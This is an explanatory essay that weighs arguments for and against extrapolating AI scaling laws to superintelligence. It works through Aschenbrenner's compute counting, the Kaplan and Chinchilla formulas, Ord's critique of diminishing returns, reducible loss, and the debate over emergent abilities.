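# Extrapolating AI scaling curves to superintelligence: the case against, and the replies

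## The forecast in dispute and the steps it takes

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved a great deal since about 2010, and developers have multiplied the computation they use to build it over the same period. Some forecasters plot its performance against that computation, find a fairly straight line, and extend it to predict superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. People who know the evidence well disagree about whether the trend supports this prediction.

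The systems in question are mostly large language models, which produce text and computer code. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the model text, has it predict the next piece, and adjusts the numbers to make the prediction slightly better, trillions of times over. The model's average prediction error is called its loss, which cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes. Researchers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.

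Loss is still used to gauge progress. In late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to follow the field, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. (Perplexity is loss on a different scale; a base model has been trained on text prediction and little else.) But people buy models for what they can do, which researchers measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, consists of exam questions from many subjects. GPT-3 answered about 44 percent of them correctly in 2020, and by 2024 several models exceeded 86 percent, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND.

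Most forecasts include a milestone on the way to superintelligence called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is roughly AI that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of domains. Other writers set a lower bar or a much higher one.

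### Three meanings of "linear"

Critics call this kind of forecast linear extrapolation, and its defenders readily talk of straight lines too. "Linear" can mean that every extra dollar buys the same improvement, that every tenfold increase in spending does, or that every year brings the same improvement. The invented figures below show how much these three claims differ.

| Year | Spending on the newest model | Test score | Gain since the previous model | Gain per extra $100 million |
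|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 20 | – | – |
| 2 | $100 million | 30 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 40 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 6 | $10 billion | 50 | 10 | 0.11 |

Scores rise by ten points with each tenfold increase in spending and by five points each year, but the return on an extra $100 million falls by a factor of ten from one model to the next. If the scores are plotted against spending on an ordinary axis, the first three models crowd into the left tenth of the chart and the curve is nearly flat after them. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances mean equal multiplications, the step from $10 million to $100 million takes up as much room as the step from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the same four points form a straight line. Both charts are accurate, but a reader who overlooks the logarithmic axis will miss that each model took ten times the spending of the one before.

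No serious forecaster claims that every dollar spent on training brings the same gain. Every's *the agi in 2027 thesis*, a commentary on the best-known chart of this kind, says the chart shows a predictably large leap for each tenfold increase in training investment, and calls the growth logarithmic. Diminishing returns per dollar therefore don't contradict the forecasters, though they do affect how long anyone will keep paying for more training.

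The serious dispute is over gains per tenfold increase in spending and gains per year, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. If the next model in the table costs $100 billion, its developer needs four years to raise the money, and it scores 60, then the gain per tenfold has held but the gain per year has halved. If spending instead stays at $10 billion while researchers find better methods, scores might still rise by five points a year.

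### From a budget to superintelligence

A developer that spent $1 billion training its latest model might be deciding whether to spend $10 billion on the next one. The sums are illustrative, but the ratio matters, because the decision depends on what a tenfold increase in spending would achieve. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence about scaling to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, which is about the size of the next run in this example. A forecaster has to take five steps to get from that budget to superintelligence.

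1. Spending buys compute. At constant prices ten times the money pays for ten times the calculation. Cheaper chips would stretch it further, and shortages of chips or electricity would do the reverse.
2. Compute lowers loss. The forecaster gets the size of the drop from a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs.
3. Lower loss raises test scores. A better predictor of text should answer more questions correctly, although nothing in the definition of loss guarantees an improvement in any particular skill.
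4. Scores stand for general ability. The forecaster treats a high mark as a sign that the model could also do the work for which the test is a stand-in.
5. The line continues to superintelligence. Here the forecaster goes beyond every model that anyone has measured, and beyond the human level as well.

One step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The developer could get its tenfold increase in compute, see loss fall exactly as the formula predicts and watch the scores rise, and still have a model that cannot do an unfamiliar job. The money could also go into rewarding a model for success at tasks, or into letting it reason for longer before it answers. Better methods complicate the forecast further because they raise ability without raising the budget. Some forecasters skip the middle steps and plot a measure of ability directly over time, as the research organisation METR does with its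 time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. This leaves them fewer steps to defend, but their chart doesn't show why the curve rises.

### Aschenbrenner's count

The best-known forecast of this type is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, soon after losing his job at OpenAI. His method was to "count the OOMs", or orders of magnitude, each of which is a tenfold increase.

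In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he began with the progress from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023). Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, he put GPT-2's training compute at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4's at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He took the increase to be 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He estimated that better training methods, which let developers get more from each operation, added another one or two. Together, these raised "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods, by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Over the same period, he wrote, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.

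He then repeated the exercise for the four years to the end of 2027. He thought two more tenfold increases in physical compute were very likely, on a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and three were plausible, on one costing $100 billion or more. He guessed that better methods would add another two, within a range of one to three. His total was three to six tenfold increases, with a best guess of about five, or 100,000-fold. But the two increases in compute he thought very likely, plus his best guess of two from methods, make four, or 10,000-fold. To reach five, he needed something close to the $100 billion cluster, which he called only plausible.

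Aschenbrenner also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has, such as by letting it work through a problem step by step or giving it tools. He thought these gains would be roughly as large as the others but could not put them on the same scale, so he left them out of the total. He expected the most from longer reasoning. Models in 2024 could make good use of hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) to think about a problem, which he equated with a few minutes of human effort. He thought that with millions of tokens they could do the equivalent of months of work.

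From this he inferred another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A jump of that size from the level of a smart high-school student would probably lead to models that outperform people with doctorates. He found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which was his test for AGI.

In the running example, if 4.5 to 6 tenfold increases in effective compute separate GPT-2 from GPT-4, one more would bring about a fifth of that progress. But nobody knows how to measure a fifth of the distance from preschooler to high-school student. School ages rank the models without showing that the gap between two of them equals the gap between two others, which a claim of equal gains per tenfold increase requires. Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison with children was highly imperfect, but he also argued that benchmark results follow consistent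 trends, and that seeing them is usually "just a matter of finding the right log-log graph" (one with logarithmic scales on both axes). A straight line is weaker evidence of such a trend if the forecaster may choose the graph after seeing the data.

The last stretch, from AGI to superintelligence, rests mainly on a different argument. In the next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner suggested that progress at the existing rate would eventually carry AI well past human level, but he mainly argued that the rate would jump. Once models could do AI research, a developer could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents of them, and these might compress a decade of progress in methods, worth five or more tenfold gains, into a year or less. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than humans at all intellectual work would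 also be better at designing machines. Aschenbrenner thought the most important obstacle was the shortage of compute for experiments. He also allowed that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate and that new ideas get harder to find. Still, he judged that a millionfold increase in research effort should speed up progress at least tenfold. He could not read that estimate off the chart, because the chart covers years in which humans did the research.

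Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out" because developers were running out of internet text for training. He also expected progress to slow after the early 2030s, because much of the growth came from one-time changes, such as raising spending from millions of dollars to a trillion and fully specialising chips for AI. He was therefore committed to steady gains per tenfold increase, but he expected steady gains per year to end. Since nobody knows how many tenfold increases AGI requires, he thought it sensible to spread one's uncertainty over them rather than over years. He estimated that this decade would see about ten, whereas Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 a decade in its prime.

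Some early critics accepted part of the forecast. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) agreed that AI would soon outsmart humans and go on to improve its own algorithms, but argued that energy and data would hold back the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner expected next.

### RAND's assessment and the current dispute

Sarma and colleagues treat trend extrapolation as one forecasting method among several, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models of the compute that human-level AI might need. Its practitioners track training compute, efficiency and benchmark scores, and project them forward. According to the review, compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which is a tenfold increase every 15 to 20 months.

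Sarma and colleagues credit the method with resting on observable data rather than theoretical estimates. Extrapolation has worked reasonably well in neighbouring fields, as with Moore's law, and scaling laws have stayed surprisingly consistent over several orders of magnitude. Analysts can also check separate trends against one another. But a method that assumes continuity cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The main gap is at the fourth step of the chain, because it is unclear how loss and benchmark scores, which researchers can measure, relate to general intelligence. The relationship becomes even less clear when developers optimise for the tests or when test questions leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues most want to see whether the next generation of very expensive models improves on tasks that are new to the models, but they concede that nobody has yet worked out how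 to design such an evaluation. Their review is best used as an overview of the field. It is not a systematic survey of the literature, and language models drafted most of its prose, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised.

Sarma and colleagues name Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo's group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, among the defenders of such forecasts. Among the doubters they name the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who think that current designs lack something that scale will not supply. The argument in late 2026 is largely about whether AI will speed up its own development. Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models have suddenly become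 very good. Smith also cites a report in which METR guesses that AI itself accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, though he cautions that the report relies on data outsiders cannot see. He contrasts these views with those of the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last, and the futurist Ramez Naam. Naam (2026) is sceptical of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* he adds that running many copies of a model in parallel increases speed more than intelligence. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sides with the sceptics but narrows their claim, saying that their best arguments concern how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction.

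## What scaling laws say each extra dollar buys

Researchers have measured the effect of compute on a model's loss better than any other step in the forecasters' argument, because they can train hundreds of small models, fit a formula to their losses and check it on a bigger one. Most of the debate about how much a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss goes back to two studies.

### The 2020 and 2022 formulas

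At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The smallest had 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the largest 1.5 billion, and the training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck. In a power law one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For compute, with the best model size for each budget, the fitted law was

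L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The exponent is tiny. Multiplying C by ten multiplies L by 10^−0.05, which is 0.89, so one tenfold lowers total loss by about 11 percent. The exponents for parameters and data were 0.076 and 0.095, and doubling the parameters therefore lowered loss by about 5 percent.

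This formula predicts that loss approaches zero as compute grows, which Kaplan and colleagues pointed out is impossible. They also noticed that two of their trends eventually conflict. Beyond around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data permits. The two laws cross at a loss of about 1.7 nats per token (the nat is the usual unit of loss). They conjectured that this might be roughly the lowest achievable loss, but warned that their numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

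In the second study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. Most of the models were much larger than those in the OpenAI study. They thought the OpenAI group had the balance between model size and data wrong. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. They had used the same training schedule for every run and taken losses from partway through it, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

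Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked the best one at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses. Each method implied that size and data should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and scored higher on nearly every test.

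The formula from the third method is the one that people usually mean by the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Together, these last two terms make up the reducible loss.

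In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit behind these constants. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 usable points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the published charts, and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. Much of the mismatch came from rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rest came from an optimiser that stopped too early because the DeepMind group had averaged its errors over data points instead of summing them, as one of its lead authors confirmed. The printed constants also implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, while the refit agrees with the 20 that Chinchilla used.

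| Version of the formula | E | A | B | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| The same fit, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

The 2022 formula adds the two penalties together, which assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that this is wrong, and that increasing model size and data together lowers loss by more than their separate effects would suggest. Its formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k, fitted along with the other constants; setting k to 1 gives back the 2022 formula. The group fitted both formulas to its own training runs of up to about 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted three runs at around 10²².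 The older formula missed by 5.17 percent on average and the new one by 0.70 percent. On another group's runs, the gap almost disappeared, with the older formula missing by 2.46 percent and the new one by 2.31 percent.

Going from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP lowers total loss by only 7 or 8 percent under the 2022 formula, so the 5 percent error on those three runs was more than half the size of the gain a forecaster would have been trying to predict.

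All of these are fitted curves, and no accepted theory explains them. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without one it is hard to tell when the laws can be trusted. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists the reason for the power law as an open question (cross-entropy is the technical name for the loss). A forecaster who extends the curve a further tenfold can rely on a long record of regularity, but has no theory that predicts where the regularity should end.

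### Ord's case that scaling is poor

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that these results, when read properly, are bad news about scaling. He does not dispute that AI has improved quickly, but he objects to how much the improvement costs.

He begins with the charts in the 2020 study, where loss appears to fall steadily to very low levels as compute rises. They look this way because both axes are logarithmic and the plotting software has clipped and stretched them so that the line runs from one corner to the opposite one. Any power law plotted like this would look the same, whether its returns were good or bad. To judge the returns, a reader has to look at the numbers on the axes, where the horizontal axis covers many orders of magnitude and the vertical axis about half of one.

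On the compute chart, Ord reads off that loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop/s-days. Halving the loss took a million times the compute. This agrees with the fitted exponent: if L varies as C^−0.05, halving L takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, which is 1,048,576. (The figure is sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a cruder curve, without correcting for the inefficiency of training in batches of a fixed size, and got 0.057, which would put the price of a halving at about 190,000.)

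To make the exponent easier to grasp, Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of compute, which is slower than taking the square root of compute four times. The compute needed therefore grows as the 20th power of the target accuracy. The data needed grows as about the 11th power, and the number of parameters as about the 13th. Computer scientists roughly count a problem as tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but Ord notes that in practice these powers are rarely above 3.

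He makes the same point with products. People saw a clear leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and another from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but by his figures training compute went from 4 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 70 times more per generation. In any other field, he says, people would expect to notice an improvement after putting in 70 times the resources. If an approach kept needing that much for each visible step, they would usually conclude that it was scaling badly. He adds that Chinchilla makes matters worse, because the DeepMind group's curve of loss against compute bends even on logarithmic axes, so each further improvement takes more compute than a power law would suggest.

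His arithmetic is right. The question is whether total loss is the thing to do arithmetic on.

### Taking the floor into account

A developer cannot reduce the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text. If that floor is 1.69 and a model's loss is 1.93, only 0.24 can be removed. Kaplan and colleagues made this point in 2020, in a passage that critics of scaling seldom mention. They imagined adding random tokens to the text, which would raise every model's loss by a constant. They remarked that distance from the noise floor would then be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might significantly improve quality.

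The 2022 formula gives the price of reducing that distance. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C is roughly 6ND, and for a fixed budget a larger model means less text. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

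This means that along the best path the two penalties keep the same ratio to each other, and a developer who wants to halve their sum has to halve both. Halving A/Nᵃ takes 2^(1/a) times the parameters, and halving B/Dᵇ takes 2^(1/b) times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the whole halving takes 2^(1/a + 1/b) times the compute. Since 1/a + 1/b equals (a + b)/ab, the reducible loss follows a power law of its own:

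L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a + b))

The printed constants give an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.154. Halving the reducible loss then takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the tokens, or about 91 times the compute (88 with the unrounded constants). The refit gives an exponent of 0.178, and halving the loss takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or 49 times the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 for both the parameter exponent and the token exponent. Raising both by that much changes the 49 to 40, and lowering both changes it to 61. The coupling that Videau and colleagues introduced multiplies the exponent by k but doesn't change the form of the result, because the same condition determines the best split between parameters and tokens.

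Halving the reducible loss takes between 50 and 90 times the compute, while halving the total loss takes a million times. In Ord's terms, if accuracy is the reciprocal of the reducible loss, compute grows as the 5.6th or 6.5th power of accuracy. Both are above the powers of 3 or less that he considers normal, so his claim that returns diminish steeply still holds. But a developer can afford many more halvings if compute grows as the sixth power of accuracy than if it grows as the twentieth.

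A 70-fold increase in compute, the size of the jump between GPT generations, removes about half of the reducible loss (48 percent with the printed constants, 53 percent with the refitted ones). This figure is idealised, because GPT-3 was trained on far too little text for its size by the 2022 standard. Still, it suggests that roughly half of the reducible loss disappeared with each leap people noticed. Such leaps would be more surprising if total loss fell by 19 percent, as the 2020 law implies.

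The table shows what the formulas give for a developer deciding whether to go from $1 billion to $10 billion. The results depend on the starting compute and the ratio between the two budgets, not the dollar amounts. The table uses two possible starting points, Chinchilla's compute budget and Ord's estimate for GPT-4.

| Formula | Starting compute | Reducible loss, before and after | Cut in reducible loss | Cut in total loss |
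|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | any | no floor in the formula | – | 11% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.241 → 0.169 | 30% | 3.7% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.157 → 0.104 | 34% | 2.7% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.140 → 0.098 | 30% | 2.3% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.084 → 0.055 | 34% | 1.5% |

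Each tenfold increase therefore removes about a third of the reducible loss, whatever the starting point. As a share of total loss, the reduction is a few percent and shrinks with each further increase. The two columns on the right describe the same models, so people can make scaling look hopeless by quoting the last column or healthy by quoting the one before it.

The table also shows that Ord's figure of a million understates the problem, if total loss is the right measure. Half of the total loss at Chinchilla's budget would be just under 1, which is well below the floor, so no amount of compute could reach it. Under the 2022 formula, unlimited compute could lower Chinchilla's total loss by at most 8 to 12 percent, depending on the constants. This is a reason to distrust total loss as a measure, because it includes the floor, and so a perfect predictor of text would score barely better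 than a model from 2022.

The floor also accounts for much of the bend that Ord noticed in the Chinchilla curve. On logarithmic axes, a power law plus a constant flattens as it nears the constant. Under the printed formula, the effective exponent for total loss falls from about 0.07 at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the smallest of the nine budgets, to about 0.02 at Chinchilla's budget. It passes through 0.05, Kaplan's value, at around 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is within the range of compute that the OpenAI group explored. The two groups used different text, so the match is only rough. Subtracting the floor makes the fitted line straight. The floor may not explain all of the bend, though, because Hoffmann and colleagues reported further bending in their estimates of the best model size for large budgets, and their formula leaves it out.

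### How much weight the floor can bear

Reducible loss has a serious weakness as a measure because nobody has observed the floor, E. Researchers infer E from the way the losses of finite models level off, then subtract it from a loss that is only slightly larger. The refit's estimate of E, which has a standard error of 0.03, differs from the printed one by 0.13. That gap is about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the printed formula. E also depends on the text used, so a developer who switches to cleaner text, or to more computer code, gets a different floor. A forecaster can say with some confidence that a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, but should be less confident about how much remains.

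A third measure, perplexity, changes the comparison again. Loss is a logarithm, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens left for the model to select from. When loss falls from 6 to 3, perplexity falls from about 400 to about 20. The millionfold increase in compute that halved the loss on Ord's reading therefore cut perplexity twentyfold, and this calculation needs no assumption about a floor. At Chinchilla's budget, a tenfold increase in compute would lower perplexity by 5 to 7 percent.

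Total loss, reducible loss and perplexity don't measure how useful a model is. Halving any of them does not mathematically imply that the model is twice as good, though Ord's definition of accuracy can give that impression. I would not choose among them by which one makes scaling look better.

Reducible loss is useful to a forecaster because it falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in spending, though the absolute gains shrink. If going from $1 billion to $10 billion removes a third of the reducible loss, going from $10 billion to $100 billion removes a third of what remains. The second step therefore brings two-thirds as much improvement for ten times the money, so each extra dollar buys about a fifteenth as much as in the first step.

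These figures assume that the developer grows the model and the data together. If it kept Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters and spent the whole tenfold increase on more text, the refit gives a cut of 27 percent instead of 34. A second tenfold increase spent the same way would give only 16 percent. Developers may accept some of this penalty because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers.

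### Diminishing returns as old news

Some defenders of scaling accept all of Ord's arithmetic but say it is not new. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their discussion that power laws mean diminishing returns, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the small exponents mean each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, commented in November 2024 under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* that the severe diminishing returns were well known. He added that researchers had measured them and used the resulting power laws to design and forecast language models.

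Gwern's *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* argues that, because returns to scale have always diminished, the phrase should mean results worse than the known power laws predict. In the running example, a developer that spends ten times as much and removes a third of its reducible loss has got the result the law predicts. If it removes only a tenth, its returns have diminished in Gwern's sense.

This is a good standard for judging reports that scaling has "hit a wall", but outsiders will struggle to apply it. They need the curve the developer fitted for its own data and methods, and a prediction precise enough to reveal a shortfall when the expected fall in total loss is 2 or 3 percent. The standard is a weaker reply to Ord, because scaling can be predictable and still cost too much. He calls the laws impressively smooth and long-lasting, and describes them as proof of poor but predictable scaling.

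### Whether ability is logarithmic by nature

Another reply is that getting the same gain from each tenfold increase in compute may not be a sign of failure. On many individual tasks, a model's chance of success follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It starts near zero, rises over one or two tenfold increases, and levels off near certainty. Psychologists who design intelligence tests use a similar curve to relate a person's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly. If both curves hold, ability on the psychologists' scale rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so a straight line on a logarithmic axis represents steady progress.

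The argument shows that a logarithmic axis can be a natural choice, even if it also makes progress look better. But it doesn't reduce the spending required, which is a difficulty for anyone who expects spending alone to produce superintelligence. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the compute of the last, two steps take 100 times today's compute and ten steps take ten billion times. It therefore matters a great deal how many steps away superintelligence is, and the scaling laws don't measure that distance.

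### What a small gain in loss may be worth

Ord himself makes the strongest reply, which is that the value of AI systems may scale well with resources even if measures of their quality scale poorly. A company deciding on a $10 billion training run cares about what the model will earn, and a model slightly better at predicting text might do work that its predecessor could not do at all. If earnings rise fast enough, the revenue from each model can fund the next one until power, chips or data run out. Ord suggests that this could explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. He gives a similar explanation for the early enthusiasm of Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two of the researchers who bet on scaling at OpenAI. In his account, scaling was expensive, but spending could still rise thousands of times before it exceeded what a large company could afford, and the result might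 be AI that could replace more than half of all human labour.

He adds that models might become good enough to improve their own methods before the money runs out. He also thinks the inefficiency of current systems suggests that better ones are possible, since people acquire general intelligence without reading the whole internet. In his view, ordinary improvements in method lower only a constant in the cost and don't change the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues, however, hoped for better exponents and noted that simple theory suggests values nearer 0.5 for both a and b. At 0.5, halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute.

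There is a little evidence that small reductions in loss matter even near the floor. A comment under *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* describes a study of other kinds of generative model, in which loss also levelled off at a constant. When the researchers retrained those models to classify things, the classifiers kept improving even as the original loss approached its floor. Classification is a long way from replacing labour, but the result is evidence against assuming that models stop becoming more useful when their loss curve flattens.

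The monetary value of the gains is much less clear. For a model's value to keep pace with its cost, removing a third of the reducible loss has to make the model ten times as valuable. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, one participant considers the simplest estimate, which values a task by the hours of human work the model replaces. A task twice as long is then worth exactly twice as much, and justifies at most twice the compute. The participant thinks this is too simple to be plausible, and asks whether anyone has evidence on how the value of models changes with their capabilities.

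## From lower prediction error to better task performance

A developer that spends ten times as much on training can expect to remove about a third of its model's reducible loss, but it can't tell from this what the new model will be able to do. A model could become much better at long division while its average loss barely changed, because long division is rare in ordinary text.

Test scores also have thresholds. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 20 percent to the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and 30 percent to a wrong one, so it picks the wrong one. If a better model raises the correct answer to 28 percent and leaves the wrong one at 30, its loss on the question falls but it still gets no marks. At 31 percent, it gets full marks. A test with many questions smooths out these steps, provided that models don't start answering all of them correctly at the same point.

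### A ten-step task

Tasks with several steps bend the curve further. Suppose a task has ten steps, the marker gives credit only if all ten are right, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting credit is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Success per step | Steps right, on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
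| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The error rate per step halves from each row to the next. The number of correct steps rises by one and then by a half, which looks like diminishing returns, but the share of tasks finished rises by 24 and then 25 percentage points. A weaker model that gets 60 percent of steps right would finish only 6 tasks in 1,000, so a researcher who tried it on 100 tasks would probably see no successes. The gains shrink again at the top of the range, where halving the error rate from 5 to 2.5 percent adds 18 points and the next halving adds 11.

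On real tasks, a model that corrects its mistakes will do better than the table implies, and one whose early mistakes cause errors in later steps may do worse.

The same arithmetic links scores to loss. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 80 percent, the losses add up to 2.23. The chance of getting the whole answer right is *e* to the power of −2.23, which is again 11 percent. If the total loss falls by a third with each tenfold increase in compute, as reducible loss roughly does, the score rises from 11 percent to 23, 37, 52 and 64 percent over four tenfold increases.

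A longer answer follows the same curve but needs greater scale to reach any given score. Under this assumption, going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes nearly five tenfold increases, however long the answer is. All-or-nothing marking can therefore explain why a score stays near zero for a long time. It doesn't by itself explain a jump within a single tenfold increase, which would require the loss on that skill to fall much faster than the average.

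### The GPT-4 predictions

The best-known successful forecast of a task score is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company first predicted GPT-4's loss on its internal computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction, made shortly after training began, was accurate.

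It then tried the same with HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. OpenAI found that the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, roughly followed

−average(log pass rate) = α / Cᵏ

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. This is the form that the ten-token example produces. The models behind the fit had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the company recorded its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The others came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

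A correct forecast across three tenfold increases is good evidence that some task scores are predictable, even though it comes from the developer. But the method only works on problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally, because scores that are all zero show no trend to extend. A forecaster of superintelligence mostly cares about problems that no current model can solve. OpenAI also described a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which models got worse as they grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extending the earlier results would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail.

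### The dispute over emergent abilities

Before GPT-4, many researchers already expected larger models to gain abilities that nobody had predicted. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more of them. This is a problem for both sides of the debate about superintelligence, because a score that stays flat as models grow is then weak evidence of a permanent limit, and forecasters can't use a curve to predict the next ability.

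In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in model ability came from the way researchers scored the tests. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes their example of addition. If only a fully correct sum counts, performance jumps suddenly as models grow, but if each correct digit counts, it improves gradually and predictably.

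Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that some abilities still appear abruptly under continuous metrics, once a model's loss falls below a certain level. They also objected to the continuous metrics other researchers had used, such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that discontinuities remain in several of the disputed tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

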